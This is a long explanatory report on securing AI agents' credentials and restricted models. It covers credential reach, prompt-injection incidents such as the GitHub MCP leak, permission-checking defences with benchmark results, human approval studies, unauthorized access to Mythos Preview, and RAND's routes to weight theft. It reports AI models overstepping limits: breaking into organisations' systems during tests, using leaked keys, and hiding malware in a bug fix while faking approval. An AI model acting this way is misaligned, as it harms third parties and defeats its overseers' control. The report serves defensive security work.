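With mutual TLS, the company has to issue certificates and replace them before they expire. The service also has to request a certificate before it receives the token, so it often needs a separate address for these connections.

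The Agent Authenticator would take the most to set up, because it needs secure hardware, a new program on each machine and changes at many services. It would also interrupt Maya whenever an action needed her approval.

For agents in the cloud, workload identity is the easiest place to start, because OpenAI and Anthropic already accept it in place of API keys. On a laptop, a broker is more practical, since it can protect the keys that services already issue.

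## How much should an agent's credential open?

If Maya's agent misuses a token it holds legitimately, the damage depends on which systems the agent can reach with it. These include the systems the token opens directly and any others the agent can get to from there, because many systems hold credentials for other systems.

### Reach as a graph

Reach can be drawn as a graph whose points are credentials and systems. An arrow runs from each credential to every system it opens, and from each system to every credential that someone inside it can read. A credential's reach is every system and credential found by following the arrows from it until nothing new appears.

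Suppose Maya's agent needs only the website repository to fix the bug, but its token covers every repository Maya can open, including the deployment repository, which holds the scripts that put new versions of the site online.

| Credential | Where the agent finds it | Systems it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's token | Its own environment | Website repository, deployment repository |
| Test password | Website repository | Test database |
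| Cloud key | Deployment repository | Web server, customer database, backups |
| Payment key | Web server | Payment service |
| Email key | Web server | Email service |

The token gives the agent direct access to two repositories, but the agent can use it to reach eight systems in total and four further credentials. If the company removes the token's access to the deployment repository, the agent can reach only two systems, the website repository and the test database.

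The result holds only if there is no other route. If an old commit in the website repository still contains a working copy of the cloud key, the same change cuts off access only to the deployment repository, and the agent can still reach seven systems. Some routes don't involve a credential. If the company automatically publishes whatever enters the website repository, an agent that can change that repository effectively controls the web server.

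Least privilege means removing every permission that the current task doesn't need. This is hard when credentials have sprawled, because owners can't map what forgotten credentials open. Microsoft says that an intruder who takes over one program serving an AI model may find credentials for internal services, the build system and the cloud. It also reports that 51% of the program identities it observed in production were completely inactive. Owners could probably remove many of those without disrupting anything.

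### The GitHub MCP case

A token can be too broad even if it can't be used to obtain other credentials. In the GitHub MCP leak of 2025, a planted bug report led an agent to publish private code. Ganesan traces the leak to one token that covered all of the user's repositories.

The leak was possible because the agent had permission to read private repositories and write to a public one. An agent that handles bug reports for one public project doesn't need to read its user's private projects, so a token limited to that project would have prevented the leak. A read-only token would have stopped the pull request, but an agent that also had a browser might have sent the code out another way.

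### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a site where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI agent system broke into part of the company's production infrastructure in July 2026 and accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets.

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* picks out the permissions that let the intruder go so far:

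- One role could start programs anywhere in a cluster, a group of machines that a company manages as one.
- One stored object held 136 keys, so permission to read it gave access to all of them.
- Several clusters shared the credential for an internal connector, which carried full administrator rights. With it, the agent gained control of two clusters within one second.
- A GitHub token could change code as well as read it.

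Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also rebuilt the compromised machines, tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters, and changed its alerts so that staff receive serious ones within minutes on any day. Replacing a key shuts out anyone who copied the old one, but the new key gives the same access unless the company also narrows its permissions.

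### Misuse without an attacker

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an intrusion by the company's own models. In *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, Kovacs (2026) reports that OpenAI also found models using leaked keys they weren't meant to use. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that, while working on assigned tests, gained access to three organisations' systems they weren't meant to enter.

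No outsider had to trick these models, so a review that covers only how a thief might misuse a credential would miss such cases. The owner also has to consider what the agent could do with everything it can reach if it follows a planted instruction, misunderstands its task or tries too persistently to finish it. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, advises organisations to find out what their agents can reach, control the agents' credentials and monitor their outgoing connections.

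### Separate identities, read-only access and permissions per task

If Maya's agent has its own account, the company can give it fewer permissions than Maya and revoke them without locking her out. The logs also show which actions were the agent's. But if the company gives that account all of Maya's permissions, the agent can still reach all eight systems.

Making a credential read-only by default stops an agent from using it to delete files or send payments. This offers less protection when the agent can read other credentials. In Maya's company, an agent that can read the deployment repository can obtain the cloud key, which may permit any change to the web server.

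Per-task permissions would give the agent access to the website repository only while it fixes the bug, but people often can't predict what a task will need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The agent has to open the email to learn that it must summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack.

### Rules on individual tool calls

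Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and limits the values the agent may give it, such as the recipient of a message. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. In the to-do example, the rules change as the agent works:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a rule that allows only a search for that email.
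2. The to-do list shows that the agent needs more tools, so the model proposes rules for reading recent email and posting to Slack. These expand the agent's permissions and need approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model narrows the Slack rule to messages for alice, and the change takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing a rule for sending email, the proposal is an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

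Progent compares the old and new rules using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. An update is a narrowing if the new rules allow no calls that the old rules didn't. A planted instruction can't change the solver's answer, even if it changes what the language model proposes.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while outsiders plant instructions meant to redirect them. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that agents remained about as good at their tasks.

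In these runs, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The approval step therefore blocked nothing, and the improvement came from the rules the language model wrote. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. But the researchers assumed the reviewer understood security and would reject a malicious recipient, so this result doesn't show how well ordinary users would do.

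Some attacks fall outside Progent's scope. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that rules on tool calls can't stop an attack that only changes the agent's written answer. It also warns that handwritten rules are prone to error and that planted text could lead the model to loosen the rules. When Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the rule-writing model, the attack success rate rose only slightly.

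### How later systems compare

Agents without such controls can be easy to redirect. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with 500 attacks each. On average, 90.6% of the attacks succeeded when the agents decided one step at a time and 79.1% when they planned first. These attacks were more effective than AgentDojo's, so the rates don't describe agents in general.

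Suresh and Gao (2026) propose a stricter check in *AGENTCAP*. For each approved tool call, their system issues a short-lived token that covers one action on one resource for a stated purpose. Sensitive values must come from a trusted source. For example, the agent may pay someone named in the user's request, but not someone named only in a document it has read. Owners can also forbid combinations of permissions, such as access to private data together with a way to send it out. A rule like that would address the combination behind the GitHub MCP leak.

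*SecureClaw* (2026) compares a different design with Progent and CaMeL. CaMeL takes its plan from the user's request so that untrusted data can't change the plan. The table shows both papers' results on AgentDojo. Suresh and Gao's rows are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Tested by | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
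| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 3.8% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0% | 31.0% | 29.9% |
| *SecureClaw* | SecureClaw | 0.6% | 56.6% | 60.8% |
| Suresh and Gao | None | 45.6% | 73.6% | 81.4% |
| Suresh and Gao | Progent | About 5% | 59.6% | 68.0% |
| Suresh and Gao | AGENTCAP | 5.1% | 74.9% | 78.4% |

Progent does worse here than in its creators' own test, partly because Suresh and Gao restored two attacks that Shi and colleagues had left out as unrealistic. In these attacks, planted text persuades the agent to choose a different hotel. Developers of rival systems ran both comparisons, and *SecureClaw* used adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL.

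AGENTCAP's advantage in completed tasks may be smaller in practice. Suresh and Gao wrote its rules in advance from the benchmark's tool list and task descriptions, while Progent's model had to write rules during each task. A company rarely has a full list of the tasks its staff will give an agent. Suresh and Gao also ran each test only once and left testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

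With GPT-5.4, a newer model, AGENTCAP reduced successful attacks from 33.2% to zero, but the agents' task completion rate without attacks fell by 7.2 percentage points. *APPA* (2026) found a larger drop in task completion on another benchmark. With the restrictions in place, none of 720 attacks succeeded, and agents completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of their tasks. When the restrictions were loosened for comparison, agents completed 90.0% to 92.5% of their tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded.

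Agents complete more tasks if the defence helps them find a permitted alternative. When *APPA* removed the plans that show a blocked agent how to continue, the completion rate on a set of long office tasks fell to 35.0%, and still no attacks succeeded.

Strict rules can also lock out an honest agent. AGENTCAP gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8, and every refused or abnormal call multiplies it by 0.7. Three such calls reduce the score to about 0.27 (0.8 × 0.7³), low enough for AGENTCAP to withdraw all the agent's permissions. Each normal call closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample banking rules require a score of at least 0.8 for a payment. By these formulas, a single false alarm would block a new agent's payments until it had made about 79 normal calls.

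Rules can conflict in ways their authors don't notice. Suresh and Gao's checking tool found that their customer-service rules made it impossible to delete a customer record, because one rule required a permission that another excluded. Speed is less of a problem, since each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

### Delegation that can only narrow

When an agent passes work to another agent, the new credential shouldn't permit more than the original. In AGENTCAP, the second agent's token must cover the same action and resource as the first's, and it can't last longer or allow more calls. Each handover also reduces the number of further handovers allowed. In Suresh and Gao's controlled tests, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated permissions or reuse them in an unrelated session.

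Ganesan's Agent Authenticator has a similar rule and also prevents an agent from passing work to another agent whose keys have weaker protection than the user required.

These rules limit what each agent can do with its own credential, but agents can still share information. One agent might read a private file and send the text to another that is allowed to publish. To stop this, the owner has to control where the data may go as well as which agents may use each tool.

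### Human approval

A person can stop a harmful action that the rules allow, but people also approve actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks and included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

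One group approved or refused every action. A second group let a model handle the actions that looked safe and decided the rest themselves. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Method | Unneeded actions blocked | Requests per person | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
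| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The group that set rules did worst because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unneeded actions they were asked about. After adjustment, this group did worse than the one that approved every action by about 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32). The gap between rules and automated review was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

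Some approvals may have been sensible. In the group that decided every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many people might welcome. The group still approved about 32% of the other unneeded actions. Participants had no real money or data at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual.

The experiment lasted only a few minutes, too short to measure approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests automatically after seeing too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make the consequences clear. For example, it named a script without showing what the script would do. The reports describe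 cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

Professional programmers face the same pressure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, rather than growing trust in the agent. This matters for tools that treat past approvals as evidence of what a user wants. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach.

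Human approval is more practical if rules settle most decisions first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and asking a person about the rest. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. Only 6% of Progent's rule changes needed approval, which suggests that the share left for a person to decide can be small.

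The person approving an action also needs to see how it relates to earlier ones. A request to open a pull request looks harmless unless the screen also shows that the agent has just read a private repository. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequence.

### What official bodies advise

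Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised in August 2026 that each agent should have its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, and that those credentials should be short-lived where possible. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also recommends using sandboxes for riskier uses and blocking network connections by default. DIGIT adds that the agent's identity should be separate from human users' identities. The NCSC warns that an agent might find weaknesses in its own controls, so it recommends several layers of isolation.

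In May, the NCSC advised against ever giving an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and international partners, including the NCSC, recommends starting with low-risk tasks and keeping human oversight. Yan's results suggest that an approval button alone provides weak oversight.

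So far, NIST has published an initial draft, by Booth and colleagues in February 2026, proposing a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. NIST used the paper to ask industry and government how organisations should identify agents and control what they do, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a November conference session on the feedback and NIST's next steps.

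Shared Signals, an online identity standard maintained by the OpenID Foundation, lets one system notify others that an account has lost access. Ganesan's design uses it to destroy an agent's keys when the company's identity provider revokes the agent's access, so an administrator wouldn't have to find and revoke each key.

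## How do outsiders get into models with restricted access?

AI developers sometimes restrict a model to selected users because they think it would be dangerous if others misused it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its Project Glasswing programme offered the model to companies that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a similar tool. OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber followed about a week later, according to Tech Brew (2026).

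Selected users reach the model over a network with a credential, as ordinary customers do, so the restriction depends on every organisation that holds a credential. Project Glasswing began with about a dozen large companies, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organisations. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the total at about 200 by June. David Lindner, a security chief interviewed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), thinks thousands of people at the first partners probably had access, and that each new partner made a leak more likely.

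The risk of an outsider getting in grows with the number of partners that have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner independently has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, with 50 partners, and about 87% with 200.

### The Mythos Preview case

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

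Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes a report on how a group got into the model. The group belonged to a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. One member had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for another company. The group then guessed Mythos's address from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models.

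The group knew that format from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the breach to the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026.

A guessed address alone would not have been enough, because the server still had to accept the contractor's credential. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security says in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) that the users reportedly got in just by changing a model name. If so, authentication worked but authorization failed: the server recognised a real contractor but didn't check whether that contractor was allowed to use this model. Fry was commenting from outside Anthropic, which has not confirmed this detail. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos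 AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) adds that the outsiders exploited vendors' shared accounts and API keys, but the passages of Bloomberg's report that Slashdot quotes don't mention this.

Anthropic confirmed at the time only that it was investigating a report of access to Claude Mythos through a vendor's environment. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the company had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

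Anthropic disclosed more in August, in a 186-page report on the risks of its models. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary, describes an incident that resembles Bloomberg's but doesn't say they are the same:

| | Bloomberg's source, April | Anthropic's report, August |
|---|---|---|
| Who got in | A contractor and other forum members | Contractors at data-labelling vendors |
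| How | The contractor's own access and a guessed address | An API key obtained through a flaw in a data collection platform |
| How long | About two weeks, and continuing | About two weeks |

Both accounts also place the access in a vendor's environment. They probably describe the same incident, since the date, duration and place all match. One group could have used the guess to find out which model to ask for and the platform's flaw to get the key. But two groups of contractors may have got in separately.

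Anthropic says it contained the incident in the August report within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that no one accessed customer data or the model's weights. The exposure lasted two weeks, so nearly all of it passed before Anthropic knew. Hart (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, points out that a reporter, not Anthropic, uncovered the access, though Anthropic could have spotted it in its own usage logs.

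Nobody has published the vendor's name, the number of people involved or a record of what they asked the model. Bloomberg's source said that the group built simple websites and avoided cybersecurity tasks, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source also said that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. According to the August report, the key opened several models, which fits this claim but doesn't confirm that the others were unreleased. Lindner concluded that China must already have access too, but gave no evidence beyond the ease of this break-in.

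### The xAI keys

In 2025 a leaked key gave access to unreleased models at xAI. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that a member of xAI's technical staff had published the key on GitHub. GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including an unreleased version of Grok, a development model and one named "grok-spacex-2024-11-04", which appeared to have been trained on SpaceX's data.

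GitGuardian had alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian told xAI's security team. The team asked GitGuardian to file the report through xAI's bug bounty programme. A few hours later the repository disappeared from GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity reports no sign that a stranger used the key.

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported a second leak that July, in which Marko Elez, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency, published an xAI key in a script. According to a copy of the article at Fullerton College, the key gave access to at least 52 models, the newest named "grok-4-0709". This case is weaker evidence about restricted access, because the count doesn't distinguish private models from public ones.

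### METR's four categories

Outside evaluators need unusually powerful credentials. METR, for example, has tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It sorts its data and credentials by sensitivity:

| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Published results and transcripts | None listed |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models | Keys to public models |
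| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and transcripts from private models, or with hidden reasoning | Keys to private models, hidden reasoning or models without production safeguards |
| 4. Highly sensitive | Model designs, training methods, release dates and internal incidents | None listed |

METR puts categories 3 and 4 behind information barriers, so only some staff can reach them, and has lighter rules for categories 1 and 2. Category 3 includes public models with their safeguards turned off and models that a government has restricted. The key stolen from METR in March was in category 2.

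### Why category 3 keys are more dangerous

A thief with an ordinary key still faces the developer's safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers in real time and block those that involve, for example, writing malware. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that cyber evaluators and some early partners use models with these safeguards reduced, so that tests measure what the model can do and partners can use it for defence. A thief who steals such a partner's key can use the model with the same reduced safeguards.

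Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute indicate what such a model can do. rud.is reports that the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026 with safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs, or about 8%, models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, the model tried to add malware to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to fake approval for the change. Nobody had told the models to attack these targets. A thief could choose the target and keep trying, but would also have to supply the tools and internet connection that the institute gave the models.

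Hidden reasoning is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Developers often show customers only a summary of it, because rivals can use the full text for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anyone with a key that shows the full reasoning can bypass this defence. Anthropic tested its summaries by training models on transcripts that contained them. These models gained clearly less in coding and cybersecurity than models trained on the full text, but results for biology were mixed.

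Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them makes a model measurably better at high-risk tasks. A thief who collected one transcript every ten seconds would have 10,000 in about 28 hours, far less than the two weeks that Mythos was open. Revoking the key would stop further copying, but the thief could keep training on the transcripts they already had.

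Access without safeguards doesn't always lead to harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a mistake that left the filters off from May 2025 to April 2026. According to rud.is, it affected about 50,000 people whom only the vendors had vetted. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. It had to search for misuse after the fact because the mistake also stopped the filters from recording what they would have flagged.

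### The campaign against METR in May 2026

In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models (the most advanced ones). METR doesn't say who gave the warning or what evidence there was for the motive.

METR saw the attackers use AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses. They scanned newly launched services, tried to obtain OAuth tokens and sent staff deceptive messages. They also tried passwords that had leaked from other sites, in case METR's staff had reused them.

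During the same period, METR's public website for reading test transcripts had a serious weakness. Visitors could query a database that was supposed to return only public data, but a bug could expose unpublished results. Some category 3 transcripts were also in that database by mistake. The attackers briefly tried the query page, but METR found no sign that they noticed the bug. An independent researcher did notice it and reported it for a reward.

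After the warning, METR shut down nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data. It also took the faulty page offline, but restored it a few days later without having noticed the bug. METR now runs public services on separate systems, so a similar mistake can't expose internal data. It has also shortened the life of its credentials, narrowed their scope and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

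### What each control would have done

The table applies six controls to these cases. The Mythos column follows Bloomberg's account, and the METR column assumes that the attackers had stolen a credential.

| Control | Mythos Preview | First xAI key | METR in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named users instead of shared accounts | Identifies the contractor | No effect, as the key belonged to one employee | Shows whose login the attackers took |
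| Tokens bound to devices | Stops others using a copied token, unless the contractor helps | Makes the published key useless | Makes a copied token useless, but not necessarily a stolen password |
| Network limits | No effect on requests from the vendor's systems | Blocks strangers | Blocks use from outside METR |
| Expiry at the end of a contract | Helps only if the contract had ended | No effect on a current employee | Removes former contractors' logins |
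| Limits per partner | Blocks Mythos | Doesn't apply to staff, though a similar limit would block most of the 60 models | Limits which models the thief can use |
| Usage review | Could reveal the access on the first day | Could reveal strangers' requests | Could reveal unusual use |

Limiting each partner's credential to specific models would have helped most in the Mythos case. A request for Mythos from a vendor without permission to use it would have returned a 403 error, even with the right address. Underhill recommends addresses that outsiders can't predict. This would have prevented them from guessing the Mythos address, but an address is hard to keep secret because it appears in every partner's settings and logs.

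Expiry would have helped with the xAI key if the date had not depended on a contract. At least 59 days passed between GitGuardian's first and second alerts. A key that expired after 30 days would have stopped working before the second alert, whether or not the employee read the first.

Usage review works best when it checks who is calling as well as what they ask. A monitor that looks for hacking would not flag a request to build a website. But Anthropic allowed only a short list of organisations to use Mythos, so a request from anyone else was suspicious whatever it contained. Checking the caller also takes little enough compute to do for every request, while content checks may cover only a sample. For some of Anthropic's internal traffic, its main monitor checks at most 0.2% of requests.

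Some customers don't want the developer to keep any record of their requests, which makes later review impossible. Anthropic intends to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. It says it has caught several attacks that used compromised accounts or keys only by comparing many requests over time. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) instead describes a system that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining data.

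### What tighter access costs

Strict controls also slow down work that makes models safer. After Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during outside tests, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks, as WDEZ reports. It then asked evaluators to keep API keys outside the test environment, have the model try to escape before each evaluation, and monitor every run. These steps take time that a small research group may not have before a model's release.

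Outside testers find problems that developers miss. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR also had access to four companies' internal models, which let it conclude that AI agents inside those companies could plausibly begin running without anyone's knowledge. METR could not have tested this with public models alone.

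Restrictions can also keep defenders from using a model. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reportedly had no access to Mythos while the Discord group was using it.

U.S. Senate (2026), a letter from five senators to the administration, describes a restriction that shut out more users than it covered because the developer couldn't apply it precisely. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out all users within hours. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and the department lifted the order after 18 days.

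Controls that identify individual users could make such shutdowns narrower. If Anthropic had verified the nationality of each person at its partner organisations, it could have suspended access only for the people the order covered. But partners would have to collect and share personal data about their staff, and new researchers would have to wait for verification before starting work.

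## Can a stolen credential lead to the theft of model weights?

A stolen credential can lead to the theft of a model's weights if it gives an attacker access to a system that can read them, or a way to reach such a system. No theft of a frontier model's weights through a leaked credential is publicly known, though one could easily stay hidden.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Someone who steals a key to an endpoint, even a restricted endpoint, has to send every request to the developer's servers, where the developer can record and filter the requests or revoke the key. Someone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer can't get that copy back, and revoking the credential only prevents further copying.

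Most work on this problem starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, which interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, and the thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. Training a comparable model costs far more. RAND cites nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

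### What has to read the weights

Several kinds of program and some people need access to the weights:

- Training jobs save the weights regularly and reload them after a failure.
- Serving machines load them to answer requests from customers and from the developer's own staff.
- Researchers train the model further or study how it works inside.
- A few engineers copy the weights to new data centres.
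- Another organisation may run the model on its own machines, if the developer allows it.

Each of these needs a credential, which often belongs to a machine rather than a person. A customer's API key doesn't need access to the weights, because the serving machine loads them with its own credential, then processes the customer's text and returns a response. The key only determines whether the machine accepts the request and who pays for it.

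A thief with an API key can still use the model's answers to train an imitation or calculate some of the weights, both of which RAND counts as ways to steal a model. A flaw in the serving software might also let the thief run commands on the machine with a specially written prompt, which would give the thief whatever access that machine has.

### RAND's 38 attack routes

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories:

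| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Finding an exposed key |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking its encryption |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
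| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading a machine's electromagnetic signals |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain | 3 | Hiding malicious code in a library |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

The four credential routes are tricking staff, guessing passwords, finding exposed credentials and using one break-in to collect more credentials. RAND notes that a stolen credential can be the whole attack or only the first step. For example, a thief with an employee's login might reset the counter that limits a customer's requests and collect enough of the model's answers to train an imitation of it.

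RAND is particularly worried about "break glass" accounts, which give a few people access to everything in an emergency or for legal reasons. Such an account may give access to all the encryption keys at once, and its holder may work in a legal department with little security training.

### The five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

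| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second login step, a record of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, physical security keys for staff |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few readers, no direct copying, approval by two people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Encryption in use, hardware limits on outgoing data |
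| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The levels are only a guide to how much protection a set of measures gives. A developer that adopts every SL3 measure can still lose the weights if it forgets an old copy of them on a poorly protected server.

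### Controls that interrupt a theft

Suppose malware takes a GitHub token from an engineer at an AI company. The token doesn't open the weights, but the thief might reach them in four steps:

1. The thief uses the token to change the program that the serving machines run.
2. The company's automated system installs the new version.
3. The program loads the weights as usual, with the machines' own credential.
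4. The program sends the weights to the thief in pieces.

Requiring approval by two people can stop the first step. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and nobody may be able to bypass this rule. The rule fails if the thief has both people's credentials, as in the LiteLLM attack of October 2026. Requiring a physical security key for each approval makes this harder, because a copied token is no longer enough. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours, so others can notice a change made overnight.

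Limiting how many people can read the weights reduces the number of credentials worth stealing. Under RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), nobody has permanent access to the weights. At most 100 people can run their own code on them through a system that limits the code's output, at most 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 can make copies.

An encrypted file is useless to a thief without the key that decrypts it. SL2 requires developers to keep these keys in a key management system and not in ordinary files. But a machine that serves the model has to decrypt the weights to use them, and a thief who controls that machine could copy the decrypted weights.

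Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. A sealed part of the chip creates the decryption key and never releases it. It runs only code that the developer has checked and signed, and it outputs only the model's answers. The altered program in the example would have no valid signature, so it couldn't decrypt the weights. But the protection depends on who can sign code, because LiteLLM's own release process signed the malicious version. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in 2024 the version for AI chips wasn't ready for production and didn't protect against physical attacks.

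### How long it takes to copy a model

A limit on outgoing data slows the last step. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in one byte, fills 1 terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so copying the model takes about 13 minutes:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1.25 gigabytes per second = 800 seconds

In Codatus's experiment, AWS took at least 4.5 hours to restrict a leaked key. In that time, a thief downloading at about 1.2 gigabytes a second could copy a 1-terabyte model 20 times. At 1 megabyte a second, one copy would take about 11.6 days, which gives the developer a real chance to notice.

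The table also includes two limits from RAND's report, an example for researchers' access at SL3 and the suggested limit for everything leaving a protected system at SL4. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will take only four bits (half a byte) of each weight, because models still work fairly well at that precision.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (1 terabyte) | Four-bit copy (500 gigabytes) |
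|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days |
| 5% of the full size a year (SL4) | 20 years | 10 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (SL3 example) | 285 years | 143 years |

These times assume the thief can use the whole allowance but only one copy of the model. A thief who controlled 20 separate systems, each with its own 5% limit, could take a different part from each and have the full file in a year.

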